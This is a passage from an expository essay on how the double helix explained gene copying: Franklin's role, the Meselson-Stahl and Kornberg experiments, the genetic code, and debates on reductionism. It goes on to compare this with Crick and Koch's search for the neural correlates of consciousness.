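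Watson and Crick still had to fit the bases inside the helix. Adenine and guanine are large bases with two rings of atoms, and cytosine and thymine are smaller, with one ring. It was hard to see how an irregular sequence of them could fit inside a regular helix. Watson first tried pairing each base with another of the same kind. This too would have suggested a way of copying, since a chain could attract a second chain identical to itself. But two adenines take up more room than two thymines, so the backbones would have had to bulge in some places and pinch in at others.

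The textbook formulas Watson was using also had some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places, as Jerry Donohue, an American chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, pointed out. The same base can exist in more than one form, depending on where a hydrogen atom sits, and its form affects which other bases it can bond to. When Watson corrected the formulas, he found that adenine fitted thymine and guanine fitted cytosine. Each pair has one large base and one small one, and the two pairs are almost exactly the same shape. Either pair can also be flipped, so any sequence of bases will fit between the same two regular backbones.

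The pairing also explained why Chargaff always found about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine, even though the proportions of the bases varied between species. If every adenine sits opposite a thymine, and every guanine opposite a cytosine, the amounts in each pair must match. In DNA that is 30 percent adenine, for example, another 30 percent must be thymine, and guanine and cytosine must share the remaining 40 percent equally. The pairing doesn't determine how much of the DNA is adenine, so that proportion can differ between species. If each base had instead paired with its own kind, Chargaff's equalities would have been a coincidence, because any proportions would have been possible.

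In the finished model, two chains form right-handed helices around the same axis and run in opposite directions. The phosphorus atoms are 10 Å from the axis, and the flat pairs of bases lie across the middle, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Each pair is 3.4 Å above the one below and turned 36° from it, so the helix makes a full turn every ten pairs, or 34 Å.

### Franklin's part in the discovery

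The best-known version of the story comes from Watson's 1968 memoir, in which the turning point was a photograph. Without Franklin's knowledge, Wilkins showed Watson a very clear picture of form B, now known as Photograph 51, which Franklin and Gosling had taken in May 1952. Watson wrote that he saw at once that DNA was a helix, and people have often concluded that Franklin had the picture for months without understanding it.

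The historians Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort rejected this account in 2023. They had found a draft article that a journalist wrote for Time magazine in 1953 in consultation with Franklin, and a letter to Crick from one of her colleagues. According to the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023), they concluded that Franklin was "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix", with Wilkins, Watson and Crick. They did not deny that Watson and Crick had used research from her laboratory without permission, as the Associated Press reported in *Rosalind Franklin’s role in DNA discovery gets a new twist* (2023).

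Cobb went further in his 2025 biography of Crick, writing that Photograph 51 played "no part in the discovery of the double helix" (quoted in the historian Angela Creager's review of the book, *Doing Someone Else's Crossword*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books). Klug thought the photograph made a deep impression on Watson and prompted him and Crick to start building models again. It may well have encouraged them, but they could not have learned from it about the C2 symmetry, which Franklin had measured in form A. They learned of that from a report on the King's group's unpublished work, written for the Medical Research Council, which funded both laboratories. Their colleague Max Perutz gave them the report in February 1953.

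Franklin lost time in 1952, when a misleading picture from one fibre made her doubt that form A was a helix. But her notebooks show that by 24 February 1953 she thought both forms had two chains. A draft she finished on 17 March, before she had seen the Cambridge model, describes two helical chains around one axis, with the phosphates outside and the bases inside. She knew about Chargaff's ratios. In the paper she and Gosling submitted on 6 March, they suggested that adenine and guanine were interchangeable in the structure, as were cytosine and thymine. This would allow "an infinite variety of nucleotide sequences" and explain how DNA could be biologically specific.

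Franklin had not yet realised that the chains of form B run in opposite directions, or that each base has only one possible partner. Klug and Crick agreed that she would have solved the structure without the Cambridge model, though her results would have come out gradually.

Watson and Crick's announcement in April 1953 did not make clear how much they had relied on the King's data. They wrote that they had not known its details when they devised their structure, and thanked Wilkins and Franklin only for a general knowledge of unpublished results and ideas. They were more open in their full account, *The Complementary Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1954). Klug quotes their admission there that without the King's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible", but notes that they still did not mention how they had learned of the symmetry. According to Creager,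 Cobb found no evidence that Franklin thought they had stolen her data. She later became friends with Crick and his wife, and stayed with them while recovering from surgery.

### Copying ten bases by hand

Crick (1953) explained the copying mechanism in a letter to his son Michael on 19 March, using a sequence of seven bases. The same exercise with ten covers one full turn of the helix. Write A, T, G and C for the four bases, and suppose one chain reads ACGTTAGCCA. Since A pairs only with T, and G only with C, the other chain must read TGCAATCGGT. To copy the molecule, separate the chains and give each base a new partner by the same rule:

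| | Old chain | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| First new molecule | ACGTTAGCCA | TGCAATCGGT |
| Second new molecule | TGCAATCGGT | ACGTTAGCCA |

There are now two molecules, each with the same pair of sequences as the original. In this process, called template copying, each strand determines the sequence of its new partner. Each new molecule has one old strand and one new one, a prediction that Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl later tested.

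There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten bases, and only one of them will fit as the partner of a given ten-base chain. For a chain of a thousand bases, the number of possible sequences is 603 digits long, and the same two pairing rules work for all of them. These rules meet the hardest of Muller's demands, because a cell supplied with the four kinds of unit can copy a new sequence as easily as an old one.

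The pairing rules depend on the shape of the double helix as well as on the bases. Crick told his son that free-floating bases could pair in other ways, and that only the shape of the model limits them to these pairs. In *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid*, Watson and Crick (1953) suggested that during copying, loose units might attach to the old chain by hydrogen bonds but link into a new chain only if they were in the right positions to form a double helix, which a wrong base would prevent. So the organisation of the parts matters as much as the parts, as the definitions of a mechanism require.

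Muller had also required that a gene be able to copy its own mutations. Watson and Crick suggested that a mutation happens when a base briefly takes one of its rarer forms, with a hydrogen atom in an unusual place. Adenine in its rare form can pair with cytosine. Suppose this happens to the sixth base of ACGTTAGCCA just as it is getting a new partner:

| | One chain | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Original molecule | ACGTTAGCCA | TGCAATCGGT |
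| After one copying, with the mistake | ACGTTAGCCA | TGCAACCGGT |
| After the chain with the mistake is copied | ACGTTGGCCA | TGCAACCGGT |

The adenine soon returns to its normal form, which leaves it opposite a cytosine that does not fit. When the molecule is next copied, these two chains separate, and the adenine pairs with a thymine and the cytosine with a guanine. After two rounds of copying there are four molecules, three with the original sequence and one with a G-C pair in place of the A-T pair. Because the altered molecule contains only normal pairs, the cell will copy it as accurately as it copies an unchanged gene, and the mutation will persist.

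This account of how mutations start was less secure than the account of how they persist. Several years later, in the review chapter *DNA*, Crick admitted that the new data on mutations did not fit the model in any simple way. Mutations occurred much more often at certain "hot spots" in a gene than elsewhere, and nobody knew why.

The structure also suggests how a gene can be both stable and easy to copy. Strong chemical bonds along each chain keep the bases in order, while the bonds between the chains are weak enough to break without disturbing that order. DNA has a regular backbone and an irregular sequence, which makes it fairly close to the aperiodic crystal that Schrödinger had imagined.

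### How much Watson and Crick claimed

In their April paper, Watson and Crick wrote that the structure "must be regarded as unproved" until someone had checked it against better X-ray data. In the paper's only sentence on copying, they wrote that the pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". A month earlier, in the letter to his son, Crick had written that they thought they had found "the basic copying mechanism by which life comes from life". He later explained that they kept the sentence in the paper brief because Watson worried that the structure might be wrong. When they wrote their first draft, they had not seen the King's papers and did not know how well the evidence would support their structure.

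Watson and Crick had seen that evidence by the time they wrote their May paper. It gave their structure what they called qualitative support and ruled out all the earlier ones. They now set out the copying scheme in full and proposed that the sequence of bases is "the code which carries the genetical information", but they did not say how a cell would use the code to make anything.

Watson and Crick noted that biologists had often supposed that a gene acts as a template, either for a direct copy or for a "negative" that then produces the original again. But nobody had explained in detail how this would work in terms of atoms and molecules. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, the earlier proposals were sketches of a mechanism, and base pairing supplied the most important missing step.

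Watson and Crick also did not know what raw materials the cell used, whether it needed an enzyme to join them up, what the protein in chromosomes did or what made the two chains separate. The separation looked especially hard to explain. The chains wind around each other about 150 times for every million units of molecular weight, and chemists had extracted DNA molecules with weights of up to 8 million. To copy one of the largest, a cell would have to undo some 1,200 turns. Watson and Crick called their whole scheme speculative and admitted that it was hard to see how a cell could do this "without everything getting tangled", but they did not think the objection would be fatal.

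These gaps did not affect the central inference. If the chains separate and only the right partners can join each one, the result will be two molecules with the original sequence, whatever pulls the chains apart. But the model could not show that cells actually copy DNA this way.

### Why a correct structure can explain very little

Two years before the double helix, Pauling had correctly worked out the structure of the alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, by building models. It was a major achievement in chemistry, and Bragg, who had failed to solve the same problem, called his own attempt the greatest fiasco of his scientific life. But the alpha helix did not reveal what proteins do. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and keratin, which makes up hair, both contain a great deal of it despite their different functions.

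In the double helix, the hydrogen bonds between the chains connect the bases, the only parts that vary, which is why the sequence of one chain determines the sequence of the other. In an alpha helix, the hydrogen bonds run from one turn of the coil to the next and link atoms in the protein's backbone, which is the same for nearly every amino acid. The side groups that distinguish amino acids stick out from the coil, and what a protein does depends largely on them. In Pauling's proposed structure for DNA, phosphates held three chains together, and these are also the same all along the molecule.

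Klug writes that when the King's group began its work, no one, not even Watson, imagined that the structure alone would indicate how DNA copies itself. He adds that the crucial feature is the pairing of the bases rather than the more eye-catching double helix. Someone could have traced the exact path of both backbones, as Franklin very nearly had by March 1953, and still not have known how a gene is copied.

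## How the model was tested and what it left unexplained

In 1953 nobody had direct evidence that cells use template copying. Watson and Crick expected the problem of untwisting the chains to be solved. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had become a leading phage researcher, thought the problem was a good reason to look for another scheme.

### Three ways to copy a double helix

Delbrück (1954), in *On the Replication of Desoxyribonucleic Acid (DNA)*, described the sequence of bases as "a linear message written in a four-symbol code". He did not dispute the structure, but he doubted that a cell could get the chains apart. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's entry on his paper, he thought that sliding the chains past each other lengthwise or untwisting them would be too inefficient. A cell could instead cut one chain wherever the two cross, pass the other through the gap and seal it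 again, but he expected such a break to make the molecule unstable. A cell also could not cut both chains and swap the loose ends, because the chains run in opposite directions and the ends would not join.

Delbrück's solution was for the cell to start copying before it cut the chains. If the old chains are A and B, the new chain that forms on B runs in the same direction as A, so the cell could cut A and join the loose end to that new chain. If it did the same with B, and repeated this at every twist, it would never have to unwind the whole molecule. Each chain in the finished molecules would then alternate between old and new pieces.

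Biologists later called this dispersive replication. Watson and Crick's scheme is semiconservative, because each new molecule keeps one whole chain of the old one. In a conservative scheme, the old double helix would stay together and the cell would make an entirely new one. All three schemes copy the sequence correctly, so biologists could tell them apart only by following the old material. Delbrück suggested labelling it. If cells start with only labelled DNA, and then double it twice using unlabelled material, the three schemes predict different mixtures:

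| Scheme | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Half the molecules all old, half all new | A quarter all old, three quarters all new |
| Semiconservative | Every molecule half old | Half the molecules half old, half all new |
| Dispersive | Every molecule half old | Every molecule a quarter old |

### Separating old DNA from new

Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, made DNA denser by labeling it with a rarer form of nitrogen, whose atoms have a mass of 15 units instead of the usual 14. They grew bacteria on this heavy nitrogen for 14 generations, until practically all the bacteria's DNA contained it. Then they added ten times as much ordinary nitrogen and took samples over the next four generations, each lasting about 50 minutes.

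Meselson and Stahl burst the bacteria with detergent, mixed the contents with a solution of caesium chloride, a heavy salt, and spun the mixture at 44,770 revolutions per minute for 20 hours. The spinning makes the solution denser towards the outer end of the tube, and DNA collects where the solution's density matches its own. Heavy and light DNA differ in density by less than one percent, but they formed separate bands, which Meselson and Stahl photographed in ultraviolet light.

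After one generation, the DNA formed a single band halfway between the positions of heavy and light DNA. This ruled out the conservative scheme, which predicts one heavy band and one light band. After two generations, the DNA formed two bands of equal amounts, one halfway and one light, whereas the dispersive scheme predicts a single band a quarter of the way from light to heavy. In later samples Meselson and Stahl still found only half-heavy and light DNA, as the semiconservative scheme requires.

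They also heated half-heavy DNA to 100°C for half an hour. It split into equal amounts of heavy and light material, each with about half the original molecular weight. If every chain had been a patchwork of old and new pieces, as Delbrück proposed, heat could not have separated old from new so cleanly.

Meselson and Stahl showed that a DNA molecule has two halves that stay whole when the cell copies it, but they noted that they had not shown that each half is a single chain. Salmon DNA did not lose molecular weight when they heated it the same way as the bacterial DNA, so perhaps a bacterial DNA molecule was more complicated than the model, and each half was itself a double helix. In his review about a year later, Crick thought it very likely that the two chains separate, but wrote that the evidence "falls short of proof".

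Crick also described an experiment on bean roots by Herbert Taylor and his colleagues. They gave the roots a radioactive ingredient of DNA, then took it away and tracked the radioactivity in whole chromosomes. After one division both daughter chromosomes were radioactive, and after a second division usually only one of each pair was. Meselson and Stahl found the same pattern in a very different organism, but chromosomes are so much larger than DNA molecules that it was even riskier to equate the two halves of a chromosome with the two chains of a DNA molecule.

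Later work confirmed that the halves are single chains. None of these experiments showed how a cell untwists them. Biologists eventually found that enzymes called topoisomerases do this by cutting DNA, letting another strand through the gap and sealing it again. Delbrück had considered something very similar but rejected it. His mistake was in underestimating what enzymes can do, not in calculating how much twisting there was to undo. He could not think of a workable method, but that turned out to be weak evidence that cells did not have one.

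### Copying DNA in a test tube

Meselson and Stahl followed the old material through copying without changing the process. The biochemist Arthur Kornberg could change the ingredients one at a time, because he and his colleagues had found an enzyme that makes DNA outside the cell. Kornberg (1959) recalled in *The biologic synthesis of deoxyribonucleic acid* that in their first positive result, only about 50 in every million radioactive counts ended up in the product. After purifying the enzyme several thousandfold, his group could make 20 times as much DNA as they had put in.

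The enzyme needed all four kinds of unit, and when Kornberg left one out, the reaction shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. It also needed some existing DNA, but this did not prove that it was copying that DNA. The DNA might have been only a starting point, as existing glycogen is when cells make more of this storage sugar by adding units to its ends. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Synthesis of DNA, 1953-1959*, some biochemists doubted that a template could direct an enzyme, because they knew of no other enzyme that worked this way.

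Kornberg therefore supplied DNA from two kinds of bacteria, from calves and from a phage. Each time, the product had nearly the same ratio of A-T pairs to G-C pairs as the DNA he had supplied. Changing the proportions of the loose units made no difference. When he gave the enzyme all four units and a synthetic DNA in which adenine and thymine alternated, the product contained no trace of guanine or cytosine.

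Kornberg also tested whether the two chains run in opposite directions, as Crick had inferred from the symmetry of Franklin's crystals. He measured how often each two-base sequence, such as A followed by G, occurs along a chain. If the chains run in opposite directions, then wherever one has A followed by G, the other has C followed by T, so the two sequences should be equally common. If the chains ran in the same direction, A followed by G would instead be as common as T followed by C. The measured frequencies fitted opposite directions.

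When Kornberg changed the template, the product changed as the pairing rules predict, which is strong evidence for base pairing. The experiment did not settle how living cells copy their DNA. Crick pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the chains separate in Kornberg's test tubes. Later work showed that bacteria use Kornberg's enzyme mostly for repairs and another enzyme for most of their copying, though both select bases by the same pairing.

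### What the sequence is for

Template copying would work equally well if the sequence of bases had no effect on the organism, just as someone can copy out a page in a language they cannot read. Kornberg said in his lecture that the secret of how DNA directs the making of proteins was "still locked in the cell".

Crick had proposed an answer in a 1957 lecture. The published version, *On Protein Synthesis*, quotes Watson's remark that the most significant thing about nucleic acids "is that we don't know what they do". Proteins, by contrast, can do almost anything, and as enzymes they drive nearly all the chemical reactions in a cell. Crick argued that the main job of genes is to control how cells make proteins. According to his sequence hypothesis, the order of bases in a piece of nucleic acid codes for the order of amino acids in a protein. He thought the chain of amino acids then probably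 folds into its working shape without further instructions.

Crick took one argument for this from the biochemist Alexander Dounce. An examiner had asked Dounce how cells make proteins, and Dounce answered that enzymes make them. But enzymes are themselves proteins, so the examiner asked whether other enzymes make those enzymes, and so on forever. A template avoids this regress because the same machinery can make different proteins by following different sequences.

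Crick called the direct evidence "rather meagre", but some of it was good. His colleague Vernon Ingram had studied haemoglobin from people with sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited disease, and found that it differed from normal haemoglobin in one amino acid out of about 300. So a gene can change the order of amino acids in a protein. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat had combined the RNA of one strain of tobacco mosaic virus, which has RNA instead of DNA, with the protein of another. Plants infected with this hybrid produced viruses with proteins like those of the strain that had supplied the RNA. The RNA therefore carried at least some of the information about which protein to make.

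The code also needed a mechanism, since Crick could not see how a nucleic acid could hold particular amino acids in place. He and the biologist Sydney Brenner predicted small "adaptor" molecules, each carrying one amino acid and attaching to the template by base pairing. The historian Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, writes that when Crick gave his lecture, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were already finishing a paper on their discovery of such molecules.

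### Reading the bases in threes

Four kinds of base can form only 16 two-base code words, too few for the twenty or so amino acids. They can form 64 three-base words, which is more than enough. This does not prove that cells use three bases per word. Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, found a way to test whether they do without being able to sequence DNA.

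They worked with a phage gene called rIIB. Phages with a working copy can grow on two strains of bacteria, but phages with a broken copy can grow on only one of them. The group began with a mutation made by proflavin, a chemical that seemed to add or remove bases. If a cell reads bases in groups from a fixed starting point, adding one will shift every group after it. A sentence of three-letter words shows why:

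| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | SHE SAW THE DOG EAT HER PIE |
| One letter added | SHE SXA WTH EDO GEA THE RPI E |
| One added, one removed | SHE SXA WHE DOG EAT HER PIE |
| Two added | SHE SXA WXT HED OGE ATH ERP IE |
| Three added | SHE SXA WXT HXE DOG EAT HER PIE |

The first mutation broke the gene, but second mutations nearby could repair it. The researchers called the first mutation "plus" and those that repaired it "minus". Each minus mutation also broke the gene on its own. The researchers predicted that two plus mutations, or two minus ones, would leave the gene broken, and this was true of all 14 pairs they tried. A plus and a minus should usually give a working gene, unless the garbled stretch between them contains a group of bases that the cell cannot use. From earlier results, they correctly predicted which 19 of 28 such pairs would work and which 9 would not.

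These results would be the same with words of four or five letters. The evidence for three letters came from putting three mutations of the same kind into one gene. The group tested six such combinations, and the gene worked at least partly in all of them. It could work only because the protein tolerates some wrong amino acids near its beginning.

The reasoning had a flaw that nobody could have detected in 1961. Other researchers sequenced some of the mutants in 1987, and Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out an overlooked result. In the only combination of three minus mutations, one had added two bases and the others had each removed one. These changes cancel out, so the gene would have recovered whatever the length of the words. But the same two-base addition had also repaired the gene when combined with a mutation that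 adds one base, for a total of three added bases, so the conclusion was correct. Brenner called the theory a "house of cards", since no single result could support it.

Also in 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first code word. They made RNA that contained only uracil, the base that RNA has in place of thymine, and added it to test tubes of bacterial extract, each with a different radioactive amino acid. According to The Scientist, the tube with labelled phenylalanine gave the positive result. The extract had joined phenylalanine into a chain, so if the code uses triplets, UUU must stand for phenylalanine. By 1966 Nirenberg and others had deciphered all 64 triplets, three of which mark the end of a protein.

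Biologists could now follow the effects of a mutation much further. In sickle-cell anaemia, for example, a single changed base turns the triplet GAG into GTG, which puts valine in the protein where glutamic acid should be. Biologists needed 13 years after the double helix to finish working out the code. The code does not follow from the structure of DNA, since the same double helix could work with a code in which GTG meant something else.

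### Slow recognition, and a chemical objection

Most scientists did not immediately see the double helix as a solution to the mystery of heredity. The neurologist Oliver Sacks read the first paper as an undergraduate at Oxford, and wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither he nor most other people saw its significance. He began to see it only in 1962, when he heard Crick talk about the code. Crick's 1957 lecture also had little immediate effect. Cobb found that only one of the other papers from the meeting mentioned Crick's new ideas in its printed version, and the scientists who wrote it seem to have thought he was being dogmatic.

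Specialists took the model seriously enough to argue about it. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Delbrück's paper prompted so many other proposals about replication that Watson began to question his own model. A correct mechanism can look for years like one of several interesting proposals.

Some scientists, including the biologist Barry Commoner, remained unconvinced even after the code was complete. Commoner had argued for years that DNA is not the sole source of inherited characteristics, and he defended this view against critics in *Failure of the Watson–Crick Theory as a Chemical Explanation of Inheritance* (Commoner, 1968). He argued that DNA does not copy itself, because enzymes do the copying and help to select the bases. He cited Joseph Speyer and his colleagues, who had found that phages with an altered copying enzyme make more mistakes. Proteins also help to match amino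 acids to triplets. Commoner concluded that inheritance depends on a whole system of interacting molecules, and that the chemistry of DNA alone cannot explain it.

In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) thought that Commoner had misunderstood the theory. The central dogma, which Crick had introduced in his 1957 lecture, is that sequence information cannot pass from a protein to another protein or back to nucleic acid. It does not cover what the copying machinery is made of or how often copying errors occur. Crick referred readers to two other replies to Commoner, one by Alfred Hershey, who had done the blender experiment.

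Kornberg's results support Crick on the main point, that a faulty enzyme may copy a sequence badly but doesn't supply one of its own. When Kornberg used the same enzyme with DNA from different species, the product matched the DNA each time. But Commoner was right that "self-copying molecule" is a misleading description of DNA. DNA can't copy itself in a test tube without enzymes and raw materials, so a complete mechanism has to include them.

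A few biologists still go much further than Commoner. In *Genes Without Prominence*, Baverstock (2016) argues that the interactions between a cell's proteins are the real unit of inheritance, and that genes play almost no role in determining the cell's characteristics. This is a minority view, and it is hard to reconcile with experiments in which researchers change a gene and get the protein change that the code predicts.

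### Was genetics reduced to chemistry?

The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner argued in *The Watson-Crick Model and Reductionism* (1969) that the model was good evidence that chemistry and physics can explain biology. He had in mind a strict form of reduction. Scientists must connect the terms of one theory to those of another, for example by identifying genes with sequences of DNA. They can then derive the first theory's laws, perhaps slightly corrected, from the second. Schaffner thought the work on DNA showed how to do this, though he did not claim that anyone had done it for all of genetics.

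Philip Kitcher disagreed in *1953 and All That* (1984). One of his objections was that a derivation might explain nothing even if someone produced it. For example, a plant passes on its factors for seed colour independently of those for some other trait because the factors are on different pairs of chromosomes, and each pair separates without regard to the others. This explanation would be just as good if chromosomes were made of something else, provided they still paired and separated in this way. A description of every atom involved would only hide this pattern of pairing and separation.

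Kitcher also doubted that one could translate "gene" into chemical terms. Early geneticists had usually treated the gene as a single unit that mutates, crosses over and affects a trait. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer mapped the rII region of a phage and found that the units of mutation, crossing over and function differ greatly in size. The region had two parts with separate functions, but probably several hundred places where mutations could occur. Crossing over could separate mutations that seemed to be only one or a few base pairs apart. The boundary between the two parts was not fixed either. Crick and colleagues studied a phage that had lost the stretch between them, and found that some mutations in the first part now stopped the second from working.

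A Mendelian factor also doesn't correspond to any single chemical change. Any of many changes to the same gene can give a fly white eyes, and most of them would look alike in breeding experiments like Morgan's. Some stretches of DNA don't code for any protein but affect a trait by controlling when a cell uses other stretches. Biologists can usually say which DNA is involved in a particular case, but they have no general rule for identifying all and only the genes.

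Kitcher seems to be right about reduction in the strict sense, though Schaffner could reply that a good reduction often corrects the older theory, and that splitting up the gene was such a correction. Neither position casts doubt on the explanation of copying. Kitcher accepted that molecular biology had explained gene replication, which earlier geneticists had to assume. Biologists explained it by showing how the parts of DNA work together, without first translating all of genetics into chemistry.

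### What the double helix never explained

The model did not explain development. Bateson had complained of a similar gap in the chromosome theory. Nearly all the cells in a body have the same DNA, yet some become nerve cells and others become skin. If anything, template copying makes this more puzzling, since it gives every cell the same sequence. Biologists have since explained much of development by finding proteins and other molecules that switch genes on and off, but they could not have predicted these from the structure of DNA.

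The model does not explain metabolism either. In his 1957 lecture, Crick said that making a protein involves flows of energy, matter and information, and he deliberately left energy out. Other biochemists worked out how cells get energy from food, largely without using the double helix. DNA itself has no metabolism. Kornberg's group later made a copy of a virus's DNA that could infect bacteria, but it produced new viruses only because the bacteria provided the energy and machinery. President Lyndon Johnson still announced that scientists had "created life in the test tube", which dismayed Kornberg, according to the National Library of Medicine's *"Creating Life in the Test Tube," 1959-1970*.

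The double helix also does not explain how life began. Cells today need enzymes to copy DNA, and they need DNA to make those enzymes, so it is hard to see how either could have come first. Many biologists suspect that life began with RNA, which can both store a sequence and speed up chemical reactions, but this is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Crick wrote in 1970 that he had never meant the central dogma to apply to the origin of life or of the code. In the 1962 talk that Sacks heard, Crick had named two great problems for the future: the origin and nature of life, and the biological basis of consciousness.

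## Crick's plan to repeat the strategy on the brain

Crick turned to the brain in 1976, when he was sixty and moved from Cambridge to the Salk Institute in California. In a series of lectures ten years earlier, he had discussed three areas of biology where he thought vitalist ideas survived: molecular biology, the origin of life and the higher nervous system. He eventually worked on all three, and *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* (Aicardi, 2016) argues that opposition to vitalism was a driving force of his career. He started with vision and took up consciousness in the late 1980s, mostly with Koch, when many scientists still thought the subject wasn't respectable.

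### Correlates first, definitions later

Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, started from the fact that people are conscious of only some of what goes on in their heads. Someone can remember a grandfather's first name, for example, without knowing how it came to mind. So at any moment, probably only some of the activity of neurons (nerve cells) goes with consciousness. Researchers can look for the difference by asking where the relevant neurons are, whether they belong to a special type, and whether they connect or fire in an unusual way.

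Crick and Koch also assumed, more tentatively, that all forms of consciousness depend on one basic mechanism or a few. If so, it makes sense to study the easiest form first. They chose vision because biologists already knew a lot about it and a monkey's visual system is fairly similar to a person's. Geneticists had made the same kind of assumption when they studied flies and phages instead of people, and they succeeded because genes turned out to work in much the same way in all three.

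Crick and Koch set aside almost all other questions, including whether octopuses are conscious and what consciousness is for. They thought a precise definition would be premature because it would probably mislead people or leave out too much. They also postponed the problem of qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

Crick and Koch insisted on studying neurons because they thought psychology alone could never establish the mechanism of consciousness. If researchers look only at a complicated system's inputs and outputs, many different mechanisms will fit their results. *Francis Crick's Depressing Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2024) recounts a 1991 interview in which Crick made the comparison with genetics. Geneticists had to know about genes and what they did, he said, but to pin down how genes worked they had to find the molecules. They could not have learned what a gene was from Sturtevant's map,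 for example.

They even saw an advantage in how strange consciousness seems. An ordinary ability, such as judging an object's shape from its shading, could work in many ways, and it may be hard to tell which one the brain uses. Consciousness is so odd that perhaps only a very special explanation could work, which might make the right one easier to recognise.

### What explaining the correlate was supposed to achieve

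Crick and Koch (2003) admitted that nobody had a plausible account of how the brain's activity could produce the experience of red. They thought it fruitless to attack the hard problem directly, so they planned to look for the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC), hoping that once they could explain the NCC in causal terms, "this will make the problem of qualia clearer".

That hope is modest, since making the problem clearer would not solve it. Their 1998 review, *Consciousness and Neuroscience*, was similarly modest. According to a student's summary on the educational website Serendip (1999), they wrote near the end that even after finding the NCC, scientists would still need a complete theory of consciousness and its role. They also guessed that biologists would eventually stop worrying about what consciousness is and study its evolution, development and capabilities instead.

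In 1990 Crick and Koch had been a little bolder, suggesting that consciousness seems mysterious mainly because it handles so much information at once and changes so fast, and people had no experience of machines that do this. Once people could build such machines and understand them in detail, they wrote, "much of the mystery of consciousness may disappear". Engineers have since built enormous artificial neural networks, but nobody understands in detail how they work.

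Explaining the NCC in causal terms would mean identifying what makes certain neurons fire and what their firing does. Harnad granted all of this for the sake of argument and still found it mysterious that anyone feels anything. Crick and Koch had no direct answer, but the history of DNA gives their plan some support. When the King's group began, nobody expected the structure of DNA to show how a gene is copied. If people are that bad at predicting what a structure will reveal, it's reasonable to look for the NCC before concluding that it can't help. The DNA precedent is a weaker reason to expect the research to succeed, since the alpha helix was also a correct structure and revealed very little.

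In 2003 Crick and Koch used the double helix as their example of a good framework, meaning a point of view that suggests testable hypotheses and turns out to be largely correct. The double helix had suggested the general nature of gene replication, but nobody could have guessed from it that cells usually start copying DNA by making a short piece of RNA, which they later remove and replace with DNA. Crick and Koch expected their own framework to be wrong in some of its details too.

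They were less convincing about how to get from correlation to cause. They wrote that it would help to discover the order in which brain events happen. That would rule out some causes, because a cause can't come after its effect, but it wouldn't be enough to establish one. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it. To test for cause, researchers would need to change the neurons themselves, and Crick had known for years that they lacked the tools. According to *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience* (Siegel and Callaway, 2004), he had called in 1979 for a way to inactivate all the neurons of one type while leaving the others more or less alone. Geneticists could alter a single point in a gene and see what happened, but nobody could do anything comparable to a brain circuit.

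### Ramachandran's comparison with DNA

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, a friend of Crick's, drew the parallel more directly. In *Genes, Claustrum, and Consciousness* (2012), he writes that biologists traced heredity first to particles, then to chromosomes and then to DNA, and that Watson and Crick then saw that the structure of DNA explained what it does, because its two strands complement each other much as parent and offspring do. Ramachandran thinks neuroscientists might succeed in the same way, by finding the part of the brain that consciousness depends on and looking there for a structure that matches some feature of consciousness, though he calls this a long shot.

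Ramachandran mistakenly writes that Morgan showed the importance of chromosomes by producing mutant flies with X-rays. Muller did the X-ray experiments, and by then Morgan's group had already linked genes to chromosomes using mutants that arose spontaneously. The error hardly affects the argument, since geneticists did locate genes before they could explain them.

More importantly, the genetic code did not follow from the structure of DNA, although Ramachandran credits Crick's strategy with cracking it. If consciousness has what he calls a "neural code," finding the right structure might not be enough to read that code either.

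Ramachandran also recalls a seminar where someone interrupted Crick to complain that he hadn't defined consciousness. Crick replied that biologists had never sat around a table and defined life before studying it. "We just went out there and discovered what it was—a double helix," Ramachandran remembers him saying.

Crick was right that biologists can make progress without a definition of life. But the double helix explained how cells copy genes, not what life is, and for that narrower target biologists had something close to a definition in Muller's list of what a gene must be able to do. When Watson and Crick saw the base pairs, they could tell that the pairing would allow genes to be copied. Crick and Koch had no such list for experience. They knew what would count as finding the NCC, but they could not say what a mechanism would have to do to explain why its activity is felt.

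### Oscillations at 40 hertz

Their first proposal for the NCC was meant to solve the binding problem. When you watch a friend talk, neurons in one part of the brain respond to the movement of the face, those in another to its colour, and those in a third to the words, yet you perceive one person talking. No single area seemed to contain neurons corresponding to everything a person sees, so the brain must somehow mark which of these scattered neurons belong together.

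Crick and Koch suggested that the neurons do this by firing in step, roughly 40 times a second. When attention picks out an object, the neurons that respond to its features begin to fire together. Signals that reach a neuron at the same moment affect it more strongly than scattered ones, so the synchronised group has more influence on the rest of the brain. The rhythm might also put the object into working memory, which holds a few items for several seconds. They called this last idea very attractive but said it had no experimental support.

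They had better evidence for the synchrony. Researchers had recorded from two neurons about 7 millimetres apart in a cat's visual cortex, part of the brain's outer layer. The two fired more closely in step when one long bar moved across the cat's view than when two shorter bars did, as one would expect if synchrony marks neurons that are responding to the same object. But most of these experiments used lightly anaesthetised cats, and nobody knew how aware the animals were. The rhythm can't be enough for consciousness if it also occurs in unconscious cats.

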